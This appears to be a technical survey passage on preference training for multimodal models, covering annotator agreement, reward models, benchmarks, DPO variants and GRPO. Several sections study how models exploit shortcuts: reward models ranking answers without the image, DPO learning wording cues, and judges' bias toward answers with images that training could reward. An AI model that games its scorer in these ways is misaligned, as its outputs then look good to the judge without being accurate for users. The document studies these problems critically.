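People may also disagree about whether an answer needs a picture or sound. For a separate test, Ji and colleagues had 25 people vote on which modalities the answers to 100 prompts should contain. The models they tested, which called outside tools to generate images and audio, tended to produce either text alone or every available modality.

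### How often judges agree

To measure agreement, Ji and colleagues took 100 pairs from each task and had 10 annotators compare the answers, with and without written critiques.

| Task | Agreement without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers to text | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| Text answers about images | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Text answers about video | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Text answers about audio | 61.8% | 68.6% |
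| Generated images | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| Mixed text and images | 62.7% | 68.3% |
| Generated video | 60.8% | 65.8% |
| Generated audio | 58.7% | 64.3% |

Two people who choose at random between two answers agree half the time, so 58.7% is low. Ji and colleagues do not define their measure, but suppose it is the share of judge pairs who made the same choice. If each judge independently picks the better answer with probability $p$, two judges agree with probability

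$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 .$$

An agreement of 62.5% then corresponds to $p = 0.75$, so a single judge picks the worse answer a quarter of the time. For text alone, $p$ is about 0.84, and for generated audio it is about 0.71.

This calculation treats all disagreement as noise, but differences in taste could produce the same 62.5%, for example if everyone agreed on a quarter of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. Adding judges averages out noise, but if people want different things, a larger panel only measures the split more precisely. Ten votes per pair might be enough to tell the two cases apart, since noise would produce many votes near 7 or 8 out of 10 and taste would produce a mix of unanimous and even votes. The published table can't be used for this check because it contains only averages.

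A third possibility is that judges would mostly agree on each criterion and differ only when combining the criteria into one choice. The agreement figures cannot confirm this. Critiques raised agreement by 8 points for text answers about images but by less than 1 point for text alone, although the same four criteria apply to both tasks. The difference may instead come from the image, since a critique can point out a mistake about it that some judges missed. However, if all ten judges read the same critique, some may simply have followed it. Agreement would then rise even if the critique were wrong, and the study did not use misleading critiques to test for this.

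Each pair of answers in *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) comes with a written criterion, and three annotators judged the answers by that criterion alone. They still disagreed, and the team discarded 15% of the items because of conflicting preferences, after removing 23% with invalid criteria. All three annotators were doctoral students in computer science, so a broader group might have disagreed more often.

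Some reported agreement figures are much higher, but they depend heavily on which pairs are kept. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.6% agreement among professional annotators on generated images, edited images and mixed answers. Three people rated each of about 5,900 pairs on a seven-point scale. The team then removed pairs with widely spread ratings, averages near the midpoint or tied votes, and kept 3,000. This is a sensible way to build a test with clear correct answers, but a deployed model also has to answer the kinds of request on which people disagreed.

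### Turning critiques into preference pairs

Ji and colleagues also used the critiques for training, in a method they call learning from language feedback. It has four steps:

1. Annotators and AI models write critiques of existing answers, with strengths, weaknesses and suggested changes. The team fine-tunes a feedback model to write a critique $c$ when it receives a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$.
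2. The model that the team wants to align answers a new prompt, and the feedback model criticizes the answer.
3. The first model answers the prompt again with the suggestions in its input, which produces a revised answer $y^*$.
4. The revision and the original form a preference pair, with $y^*$ marked as better. These pairs go either into DPO or into a reward model for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

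In their survey *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish revising an answer from improving a model. The third step changes only the answer, and the model doesn't change until the team trains it on the pairs from the fourth step. Deng and colleagues also note that most multimodal models cannot generate images, which limits the training data they can produce for themselves.

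The fourth step assumes that the revision is better than the original. Ji and colleagues tested this on held-out prompts, with GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Revised answers won 67.2% of the time for mixed text and images, but only 56.9% for generated images, so between a third and two fifths of the pairs might be mislabeled, depending on how the team counted ties. When the initial model criticized its own answers without the training in the first step, revisions won less than half the time on every task, and only 33.4% of the time for images. The method therefore needs the trained critic, which requires people to write critiques.

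Ji and colleagues also found that critiques for only part of the data produced better training pairs than ordinary preference labels. They conclude that a small number of critiques is more effective than many labels. That may be right, but writing a critique takes much longer than choosing between two answers, and they did not compare the results for equal amounts of annotator time.

### Results for Chameleon-7B

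Chameleon-7B is the only fully discrete model in these experiments. The published version could not generate images, so Ji and colleagues first fine-tuned it on a collection of pictures to add that ability. They then trained it on ordinary preference pairs and on pairs from language feedback:

| Measure | Start | DPO | DPO with language feedback | PPO | PPO with language feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
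| InterleavedBench (mixed text and images) | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.70 | 1.35 | 1.78 |
| ImageReward (generated images) | −0.80 | −0.65 | −0.46 | −0.52 | −0.44 |
| HPS v2 (generated images) | 25.19 | 25.56 | 25.62 | 25.56 | 25.71 |

On mixed answers, ordinary DPO barely helped and ordinary PPO made the model worse. One possible reason is that the reward model learned from unreliable labels, since annotators agreed on only 62.7% of these pairs. Language feedback raised the score with both algorithms, but the gains of 0.07 and 0.15 are small, and the results have no error bars.

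GPT-4 scores the answers on InterleavedBench, and GPT-4o helped write the critiques of text and images. Some of the gain may therefore come from Chameleon learning to give the kind of answer that GPT models score highly, which human judges may not rate as highly.

### Where "5.83 times" comes from

Ji and colleagues report an average improvement of 5.83 times over ordinary training on preferences, but do not explain how they calculated it. Their results cover nine combinations of model and benchmark, each with DPO and PPO, for 18 comparisons. The other models are LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2-Audio, which take in continuous features and output only text.

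In 15 of the 18 comparisons, the gain with language feedback divided by the gain without it averages 3.7, with a median of 2.0. The ratio is not meaningful in the other three, because training without language feedback lowered the score. With PPO, for instance, Chameleon gained 0.15 with language feedback and lost 0.28 without it.

Two ratios account for half of that total. LLaVA-1.5-13B gained 0.38 points on one benchmark with ordinary DPO and 5.09 with language feedback, a ratio of 13. Qwen2-VL gained 0.02 points on a video benchmark with ordinary DPO and 0.28 with language feedback, a ratio of 14. The team rounded its scores to two decimals, so the true ratio in the second case could be anywhere from about 9 to 28. Without these two ratios, the average falls to 2.1.

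A better argument for the method is that language feedback beat ordinary preference pairs in all 18 comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same models and training data, but it would still be surprising if a useless method came out ahead every time. The evidence supports a consistent but often small benefit, and "5.83 times" is a misleading measure of its size.

### How a reward model reads a mixed answer

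Most multimodal reward models start as ordinary multimodal models. The input is one sequence containing the prompt, any images or sound, and an answer. In a typical conversion, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025, *The Devil Is in the Details*) took InternVL2-8B, which receives continuous image features, and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, the reward $r$.

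Training uses preference pairs. In the standard formula, given for example in *BaseReward* (2025), the loss for a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w \mid x) - r(y_l \mid x)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability. A difference of 0 corresponds to an even chance that a judge prefers the first answer, and a difference of 1 to a 73% chance. If 75% of judges prefer one answer, the loss is lowest at a difference of about 1.1, whether the other 25% were careless or wanted something else. The reasons for a disagreement are lost at this point.

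A reward model can judge different criteria separately if the criterion is part of its input. Jin and colleagues supply it as a written instruction along with the prompt and the answer, so the same picture can score well for realism and badly for following the prompt. They froze the vision and audio encoders of MiniCPM-o-2.6, another model with continuous features, and trained the rest on 317,000 pairs, 69,000 of which had such instructions. Without the instructed pairs, accuracy on their own benchmark fell from 65.4% to 58.7%. *Omni-RRM* (2026) describes a model that gives an overall preference and compares answers on five criteria.

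Other reward models write out an assessment before they name the better answer. A general-purpose model can do this from a prompt alone, and many benchmarks use GPT-4o this way. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), criteria written for each item improved two Qwen3-VL judges, but asking them to reason step by step did not help consistently. This fits the idea that part of the difficulty is deciding what to judge.

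A reward model does not need to use the same tokens as the model it scores. It can process the finished image with its own encoder, so one that uses continuous features can score Chameleon's images. But a reward model cannot penalize an error that its encoder fails to capture.

### Scoring from the text alone

A reward model can do well on a test without using the image. Li and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets of text answers about images, with and without the images, and then removed the images from the test as well:

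| Images in training | Images in the test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

A model that had never received an image predicted the preference labels almost as well as one that had. POVID illustrates how this can happen. It created rejected answers by inserting false details into good ones, which often added description that the question had not asked for, so a reward model can learn to penalize unrequested description without checking whether it is true. Answer length also predicts some of the labels, but balancing the lengths lowered the text-only scores only slightly.

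These shortcuts fail on other data. When Li and colleagues tested each reward model on the two datasets it was not trained on, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. In one case accuracy was 47.8%, worse than guessing. They also divided the unfamiliar test items by whether a text-only model got them right. The models trained with images scored 39.5 points lower, on average, on the items it got wrong. Harder items or doubtful labels may explain some of that gap, but it is too large to dismiss.

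To address this, they trained a text-only model alongside the main one and gave more weight to the examples the text-only model got wrong, because the image matters in those. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%.

In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) use a judge that describes the images, lists the claims in each answer and checks them against the descriptions before giving scores. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the prompt alone, without further training, raised the accuracy of a Qwen3-VL model from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. When they replaced the images with blank or unrelated ones, accuracy fell close to chance. The test items therefore seem to require the images, although accuracy on the reasoning items was only slightly above chance to begin with.

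### Benchmarks for multimodal reward models

Several benchmarks now measure how often a judge picks the answer that people preferred. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) covers text answers about images, and *VideoRewardBench* (2025) covers text answers about video. The benchmarks by Jin and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues add generated images and other outputs. *VA-Judger* (2026) introduces a test for video generated together with its sound.

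| Benchmark | Answers | Pairs | Accuracy of a leading or representative judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yasunaga and colleagues | Text about images | 5,211 | 72% (Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| *VideoRewardBench* | Text about video | 1,563 | 57.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Jin and colleagues | Text, images, video, audio and 3D objects | 3,725 | 66.5%, with ties allowed (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Hu and colleagues | Generated and edited images, mixed text and images, visual reasoning | 4,000 | 76.3% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
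| *VA-Judger* | Video with sound | 1,150 | About 58% (Qwen3-Omni without special training) |

These scores come from different tasks, so the rows are not comparable. Most of the models in the table date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may do better.

Overall scores can hide the weakest modality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first on the benchmark by Jin and colleagues, but its average leaves out the two audio tasks, which it was not tested on, while GPT-4o's average includes them. On the seven tasks that both models completed, GPT-4o scores 67.8% and Claude 66.5%. Generated audio had the lowest average of all nine tasks, at 52.6% with ties excluded, barely above chance. People also agreed least about generated audio in the study by Ji and colleagues, so it is hard to tell how much of the low score is due to the judges.

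Yasunaga and colleagues found that most models also struggled with safety. In scores reproduced by Jin and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 60.6% and GPT-4o 58.8% on the toxicity items. Hu and colleagues left safety preferences for later work, so a high score on their benchmark does not show that a judge would favour the safer of two answers.

Their benchmark is nevertheless the most relevant one for models that mix text and images in their output. To make it difficult, the team had nine AI judges compare each generated pair in both orders and discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts matched. GPT-5 reached 72.2% and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B 64.6%, while GPT-4o, which many other benchmarks use for scoring, reached only 59.7%. Judges would probably score higher on unfiltered pairs.

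Older reward models for images did even worse. ImageReward scored 54.0% and HPS v2 54.7% on generated images. HPS v2 reached 73.7% on the images chosen by Jin and colleagues, but some of those came from the dataset behind HPS v2, and many came from older generators. The Chameleon image scores above came from these two models. Chameleon's images may be closer to their training data, but small gains in either score are weak evidence that people would like the images more.

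Progress since then is hard to judge. Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a judge with only 3 billion active parameters, which scored 77.0%. Its lead of 0.7 points over Gemini 3 Pro is about the size of the sampling error on 4,000 pairs. *RubricRM* (2026) lists the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74.4% on image generation, and *Think Before You Score* (2026) lists it at 74.9% on image editing. Hu and colleagues had reported exactly these figures for Gemini 3 Pro, so they may be the older model's scores listed under the newer model's name.

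Hu and colleagues found that judges did worse when both answers came from the same model. Gemini 3 Pro picked the preferred image in 79.7% of pairs from different models but in only 70.4% of pairs from one model. Preference training often compares several answers from the model being trained, so the lower figure is usually the relevant one.

Model judges also favoured answers that contained images. On reasoning problems where one answer had images and the other had only text, GPT-5 agreed with people 88.2% of the time when they preferred the answer with images, but 38.9% of the time when they preferred the text-only answer. Gemini 3 Pro showed the same bias, but the gap was smaller, at 17.9 points. A model trained on such judgements could learn to add unnecessary images.

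Despite these flaws, benchmark scores predict how well a judge chooses among answers. Hu and colleagues had models produce eight answers to each prompt and had different judges pick the best. Judges with higher benchmark scores picked better answers, with correlations above 0.8. With GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-4o's accuracy on a visual reasoning test rose from 32% to 45%. A model has little room to exploit a judge's mistakes when the judge chooses among eight finished answers, but much more under reinforcement learning.

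Video remains difficult even for recent reward models. In *You Only Judge Once* (2026), the best one picked the top answer out of four 50.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) describes weaknesses in two earlier video benchmarks. Their answers average only 104 and 133 tokens, much shorter than the reasoning that current models write, and judges saw each pair only once, so a preference for whichever answer came first could distort the result.

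## Making preference training depend on the image or sound

Reward models can learn to rank answers about images without using the images. DPO has no separate reward model, but a model trained with it can learn the same shortcut. The DPO loss compares two answers about the same image, so the model can reduce the loss by learning any difference that reliably separates preferred answers from rejected ones, including length and style.

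The training experiments below all used models that feed continuous image or audio features into a language model and answer in text. Several used LLaVA-1.5, a late-fusion model, and none used a fully discrete model.

### How the loss can fall without the image

Let $x$ be the written prompt, $m$ the image or sound that comes with it, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, m)$, and a frozen copy from before preference training gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, m)$. The log-ratio

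$$h(y, m) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, m) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, m)$$

measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of $y$. The multimodal DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w, m) - h(y_l, m)]\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a positive constant, often 0.1, that sets how far apart the two log-ratios must move before the loss levels off.

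Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a red bus and asked what colour the bus is. The preferred answer is "The bus is red", and the rejected one is "The bus is blue, and a man in a hat is waiting beside it". Training can widen the gap between the two answers' log-ratios by linking the word "red" to the colour in the photograph. It can also widen the gap by making the model less likely to add unrequested details to answers about any picture.

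At the start of training the two copies of the model are identical, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If the gap grows to 20 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(2) \approx 0.127$. If the whole gap comes from wording, replacing the photograph with one of a blue bus leaves the gap at 20 and the loss at 0.127, although the preferred answer is now wrong.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split the model's preference into two parts:

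$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, m)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, m)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}}_{\Delta_t} + \Delta_m .$$

$\Delta_t$ is the preference the model would have from the prompt alone, and $\Delta_m$ is what the image adds. DPO rewards growth in their sum, whichever part grows, and pushes less as the sum increases. At a sum of 20, the push is about a quarter as strong as at 0, so if the model learns a shortcut early, training pushes it less to learn from the image later.

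An experiment in *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this happens in practice. The researchers trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. They tested both versions on MMHalBench, which has 96 questions about images. GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 6 and marks hallucinations, which are claims that the input does not support. The version trained without images did about as well as the other, and if anything slightly better. The images in the preference data therefore contributed nothing measurable, although both versions could still use images when answering because they had learned to do so before preference training.

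### One answer, two images

The remedy in *mDPO* is a second term that holds the answer fixed and changes the image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w, m) - h(y_w, m')]\big),$$

where $m'$ is a damaged version of $m$. The wording is the same on both sides, so a preference based on wording cancels out. In the bus example, the gap in this term is 0 and the loss is 0.693, and the push is at full strength. Training can reduce this loss only by making the answer more probable with the true image than with the damaged one.

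The model could still learn to detect the damage without ever checking the colour of the bus, so the choice of $m'$ matters. Bunny scored 2.81 on MMHalBench when Wang and colleagues used an unrelated image, and 2.96 when they used a small random crop, which is harder to tell from the original.

DPO rewards only the difference between the two answers' probabilities, so the preferred answer's probability can fall as long as the rejected answer's falls faster. A third term, the anchor, penalizes any drop in the preferred answer's probability below its starting value.

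| Preference training of Bunny-3B | MMHalBench score | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% |
| DPO and image term | 2.50 | 48% |
| All three (mDPO) | 2.96 | 42% |

The image term helps more than the anchor, and together they help more than the sum of their separate gains. About half of the improvement over DPO came from questions with a false premise about the image, where the score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. On questions about object attributes, the score fell from 3.92 before any preference training to 3.08 after mDPO. There are only 12 questions of each type, so a few answers could account for this drop. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the overall gain was much smaller, from 2.19 to 2.39.

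### Two methods from 2026

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, adjust $\beta$ for each preference pair instead of adding an image term. They argue that models overfit to easy pairs, in which the rejected answer is obviously wrong, and learn too little from hard ones. Two existing models estimate how easy each pair is. CLIP measures how much better the preferred answer matches the image, and LLaVA-1.5-7B measures how much more probable the preferred answer is. The team scales both estimates to between 0 and 1, takes a weighted average, adds 1 and multiplies $\beta$ by the result.

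With the team's settings, $\beta$ is close to 0.2 for the hardest pairs and close to 0.4 for the easiest. The loss falls to 0.127 at a gap of 5 when $\beta$ is 0.4, and at a gap of 10 when $\beta$ is 0.2. Easy pairs therefore produce larger gradients at first, but those gradients shrink sooner, so easy pairs move the model less far from where it started.

DA-DPO's clearest benefit is that the model keeps more of its general ability. On GQA, a test of visual reasoning, plain DPO on the same 180,000 pairs lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 62.0% to 45.3%, while DA-DPO left it at 59.8%. DA-DPO also reduced hallucinations more than DPO did in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a newer model. On AMBER, where models describe 1,000 images, the share of its descriptions with a hallucination fell from 70.4% to 59.0% with DPO and to 51.8% with DA-DPO.

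However, a pair can be easy and still require the image. Choosing between "The bus is red" and "The bus is blue" may be very easy for CLIP, but nobody can do it from the text alone. DA-DPO gives such a pair less influence, although it is the kind that trains a model to use the image. A text-only model would be better at detecting pairs that can be solved from their wording.

PEA-DPO also uses the image term, but chooses which part of the image to hide more carefully. For each image, Feng and colleagues make 30 copies, hide a random 9% of each, and keep the copy whose CLIP vector is least similar to the original's. This copy is meant to be the one that has lost the most important content. But CLIP doesn't receive the question, so if the question is about a small sign in the background, the mask may cover a dog in the foreground instead.

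The version they tested also replaces the usual loss with margins on the average log-probability per token. The answer term stops affecting training once the preferred answer scores 1.5 higher than the rejected one. The image term stops once the answer scores 4.5 higher with the whole image than with 9% of it hidden, which makes its tokens about 90 times as probable on geometric average. Few answers can meet that target, so in practice the image term probably never stops affecting training.

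All three methods have results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER, which also measures coverage, the share of the objects in an image that the description mentions:

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Preference pairs | Descriptions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| mDPO | 10,000 | 24.5% | 52.4% |
| DA-DPO | 180,000 | 28.0% | 57.4% |
| PEA-DPO | 22,000 | 10.3% | 46.7% |

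Much of PEA-DPO's large lead over mDPO may come from its data, since the three teams used different data. Feng and colleagues reused preference pairs from RLAIF-V, an earlier method that had already brought the hallucination figure down to 16.2%. They also tested their two loss terms separately. On MMHalBench, one alone scored 2.81 and the other 2.44, against 3.02 for both, but it is unclear from the labels which score belongs to the image term.

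PEA-DPO reached 12.8% on AMBER with the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, for which Qiu and colleagues measured 33.9% before training. Feng and colleagues describe their method as provably reducing insensitivity to images, but they prove only that the two loss terms widen the two margins they target, not that a model with wider margins reads images correctly.

### Silent police cars

With video, a model can also ignore one kind of evidence in favour of another. It may report a siren because a police car is in the picture, even if the soundtrack has none.

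Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniDPO*, extend the two-image idea to video and sound with one term for each:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda_V \mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} + \lambda_A \mathcal{L}_{\text{audio}} .$$

The video term compares the same answer when the model is given clean frames and when it is given noisy ones, and the audio term does the same with the soundtrack. Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o-2.6 were trained on about 9,100 pairs built from 1,076 videos. A vision-language model generated the preferred answers when it had a written description of the soundtrack, and the rejected answers when it didn't.

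Training with only one of the two terms could make the model worse at the other modality. One test asked Qwen2.5-Omni about things that were not there. On questions about sound, it correctly said they were absent 78% of the time before training, 63% after training with the video term alone, and 83.5% after training with both terms. Developers who train a model to rely more on images should therefore also test its accuracy on sound.

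Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026), in *Don't Let the Video Speak*, point out that noise is a weak form of damage for sound. A noisy soundtrack still belongs to its video, so the model can guess the right answer from the pictures. Their method, audio-contrastive preference optimization (ACPO), gives the video a soundtrack from another clip instead. It uses two kinds of pair:

- For a video with a swapped soundtrack and the instruction to describe what is audible, the preferred answer describes the new soundtrack and the rejected answer describes the pictures.
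- For one caption of both picture and sound, the model should give a higher probability with the original soundtrack than with the swapped one.

ACPO raised accuracy on AVHBench, which asks yes-or-no questions about sounds that the pictures suggest, from 74.0% to 79.9% for Video-LLaMA2, from 63.2% to 68.8% for video-SALMONN-2 and from 66.7% to 69.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni. In the ablation, training on only the second kind of pair made Video-LLaMA2 worse than before at questions about the pictures, so this correction can also go too far.

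### One wrong reading, four possible causes

All these benchmarks count hallucinations in the model's answers, so a developer can't tell from the results what went wrong inside the model. Suppose someone photographs a tyre gauge marked in bar, with the needle at 2.6, and asks for the pressure in psi. The right answer is about 38, but the model outputs 33.

| Possible cause | How it produces 33 psi | Evidence for it |
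|---|---|---|
| The model did not use the image | 33 psi is a common tyre pressure | The answer stays at 33 when the needle moves, even in a close-up |
| Misperception | It took the needle to be at 2.3 | Asked for the reading in bar, it says 2.3 |
| Faulty reasoning | It read 2.6 correctly and converted it wrongly | Asked for the reading in bar, it says 2.6 |
| Information lost in tokenization | The codes did not preserve the needle's position | The answer is wrong for a wide shot and right for a close-up |

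The claim is unsupported in all four cases, so each counts as a hallucination. The tests in the last column are suggestive at best. For example, a close-up also makes misperception less likely, and a model that guessed 33 might convert its guess back into 2.3 bar when asked. In a model with continuous features, the encoder can lose the needle's position much as a tokenizer can.

The image term in mDPO and PEA-DPO targets the first cause. It may also help with misperception if the features contain the needle's position but the backbone misinterprets it. It can't correct a wrong conversion factor. If the needle's position never reached the backbone, the term may do harm, because it still rewards a confident answer that the model has no basis for.

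A model can give a correct answer without basing it on the image. If its output describes every bus as red, the description will be correct for a red bus, and no hallucination benchmark will count it as an error. Changing the image and checking whether the answer changes to match is therefore a better test of grounding than accuracy on unchanged images.

### Perception in current models

Models much newer than LLaVA-1.5 still make elementary visual mistakes, though no longer very often. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of them with images. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of all the questions correctly on a single try.

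An AI judge, Claude Fable 5.2, attributed 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models to visual perception. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, attributed 72% of the wrong answers to perception, so the figure depends little on which of the two judges is used.

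More reasoning helped little on visual tasks. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model got all 16 tries at a question right, four on each of four versions. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. One would expect this if the mistake happens before the reasoning starts. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on the visual tasks, at 90.2%.

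The team selected questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the 73% doesn't represent everyday use. The judge worked from the answers, without access to the models' internal states, so what it called a perception error could have any of the causes in the tyre example except faulty reasoning. About 8% of wrong answers look more like a failure to use the input. In these, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given.

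Other recent tests show that models do not trail people on every visual task. On the real photographs in *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial questions, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category, even with little reasoning. On the simulated scenes, people did better than all the base models. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only indicative. Some apparent errors may also come from the test itself. In pilot work for *HumanSightBench* (2026), many apparent perception failures turned out to come from questions that were not specific enough.

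### Repair or caution?

A model can hallucinate less by making fewer claims, without perceiving anything better. PEA-DPO's drop in coverage from 51.0% to 46.7% fits this, and Feng and colleagues call the model's behaviour slightly conservative.

But the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image also fell on AMBER, from 7.8% to 1.9%. Together with the coverage figures, this means that the model mentioned roughly 8% fewer real objects and 80% fewer imaginary ones, so training must have removed mostly doubtful claims. The model may already have given those claims lower probabilities before training, in which case it learned to withhold them rather than to recognize objects more accurately.

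Yes-or-no questions allow a sharper test of whether training only made the model more cautious. A more cautious model says yes less often about both present and absent things. A standard statistical model of such judgements assumes that the evidence for present and absent things follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and that the answer is yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. We can then use the scores before training to calculate how many absent things the model would still confirm if training had moved only the threshold. The figures below are calculated from the published AVHBench scores, assuming that the correct answer to half the questions is yes.

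| Model, method and topic | Real things confirmed | Absent things confirmed | Absent things confirmed if only the threshold moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, OmniDPO, picture | 89% → 79% | 40% → 10% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, OmniDPO, sound | 99% → 95% | 64% → 40% | 40% |
| Video-LLaMA2, ACPO, sound | 89% → 83% | 41% → 23% | 31% |
| video-SALMONN-2, ACPO, sound | 43% → 79% | 17% → 41% | 50% |

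The effect of preference training differs by modality even within one model. Qwen2.5-Omni became better at telling present things from absent ones on questions about the picture, but on questions about sound, a higher threshold for answering yes explains its whole improvement. Video-LLaMA2 showed some of both changes. Before training, video-SALMONN-2 denied most real sounds. Training made it less cautious, so preference training does not always make a model say no more often. These calculations are rough because the bell-curve assumption may not hold, especially where a model confirms nearly everything.

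Captions are further evidence that ACPO does more than adjust a threshold. On videos with swapped soundtracks, ACPO raised the similarity of Video-LLaMA2's audio descriptions to reference captions from 13.1 to 30.6, which the model could not have achieved by giving no description. Baid and colleagues froze both encoders and the language model, and trained only the layer that connects the audio features to the language model. The audio features therefore already contained the information, and training made it easier for the language model to use.

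That also indicates what the training does not fix. In one clip a coin clinks briefly while someone speaks, and the model missed the sound both before and after training. Chen and colleagues describe a similar case in which roads on a map look much like rivers. They conclude that their method does not fundamentally improve the vision a model starts with.

A fully discrete model would be more strictly limited, because the true and damaged images would have identical codes if the damage removed only detail the tokenizer already drops. The gap in the image term would then be 0, whatever the backbone learns.

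When a model's perception can't be repaired, it is still useful for the model to express doubt where it is likely to be wrong. A model that reports it cannot read the tyre gauge is safer than one that answers 33 psi. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. But the team did not count how often the same models hedged when they were right, so it is unknown whether they hedged more when they were wrong.

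## Reinforcement learning when one network produces text, images and sound

DPO learns from pairs of answers, many of which came from other models. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained generates the answers itself, a scorer rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The scorer can rate images and speech as easily as text, which makes the method attractive for models that generate all three. But the model keeps adapting to the scorer, so it also learns from any mistake the scorer makes consistently.

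### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Most of the systems in this section use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the model generates a group of $G$ answers, and the scorer gives answer $i$ a reward $R_i$. The advantage of an answer is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)} .$$

Suppose four answers to one prompt get rewards of 4, 6, 6 and 8. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely, and the two average answers have no effect. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, so it doesn't need the extra network that PPO trains to predict rewards.

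Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *UniGRPO*, write the contribution of one text token in answer $i$ as

$$\min\big(r\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The objective averages these contributions over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in the group. Clipping limits the size of each update. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in a good answer earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%. The last term penalizes drift from a frozen reference model.

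GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes their scale. Rewards of 7.0, 7.1, 7.1 and 7.2 produce the same advantages as 4, 6, 6 and 8. If the difference between 7.0 and 7.2 is within the scorer's noise, GRPO trains on that noise as strongly as it would on a large difference in reward.

### One score for a thousand tokens

Every token of an answer gets the same advantage. If an answer has 60 text tokens and 1,024 image tokens, the image tokens make up 94% of the terms in the average, and with 4,096 image tokens the share is almost 99%. The formula does not correct this imbalance, although, as with the pretraining loss, a modality's share of the terms is not the same as its share of the learning.

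The shared advantage would be a problem even with equal numbers of tokens. Suppose someone asks how to tie a bowline, and the model writes correct instructions but draws a different knot. If the scorer gives this answer a low reward, training makes the correct instructions less likely too. Other samples will pair the same instructions with a good drawing, so the errors partly cancel out, though this can take many samples. Suppose the reward is the sum of a text score and an image score, which are independent and normally distributed, and the image score's standard deviation is three times as large. An answer with better-than-average text then gets a positive advantage only about 60% of the time.

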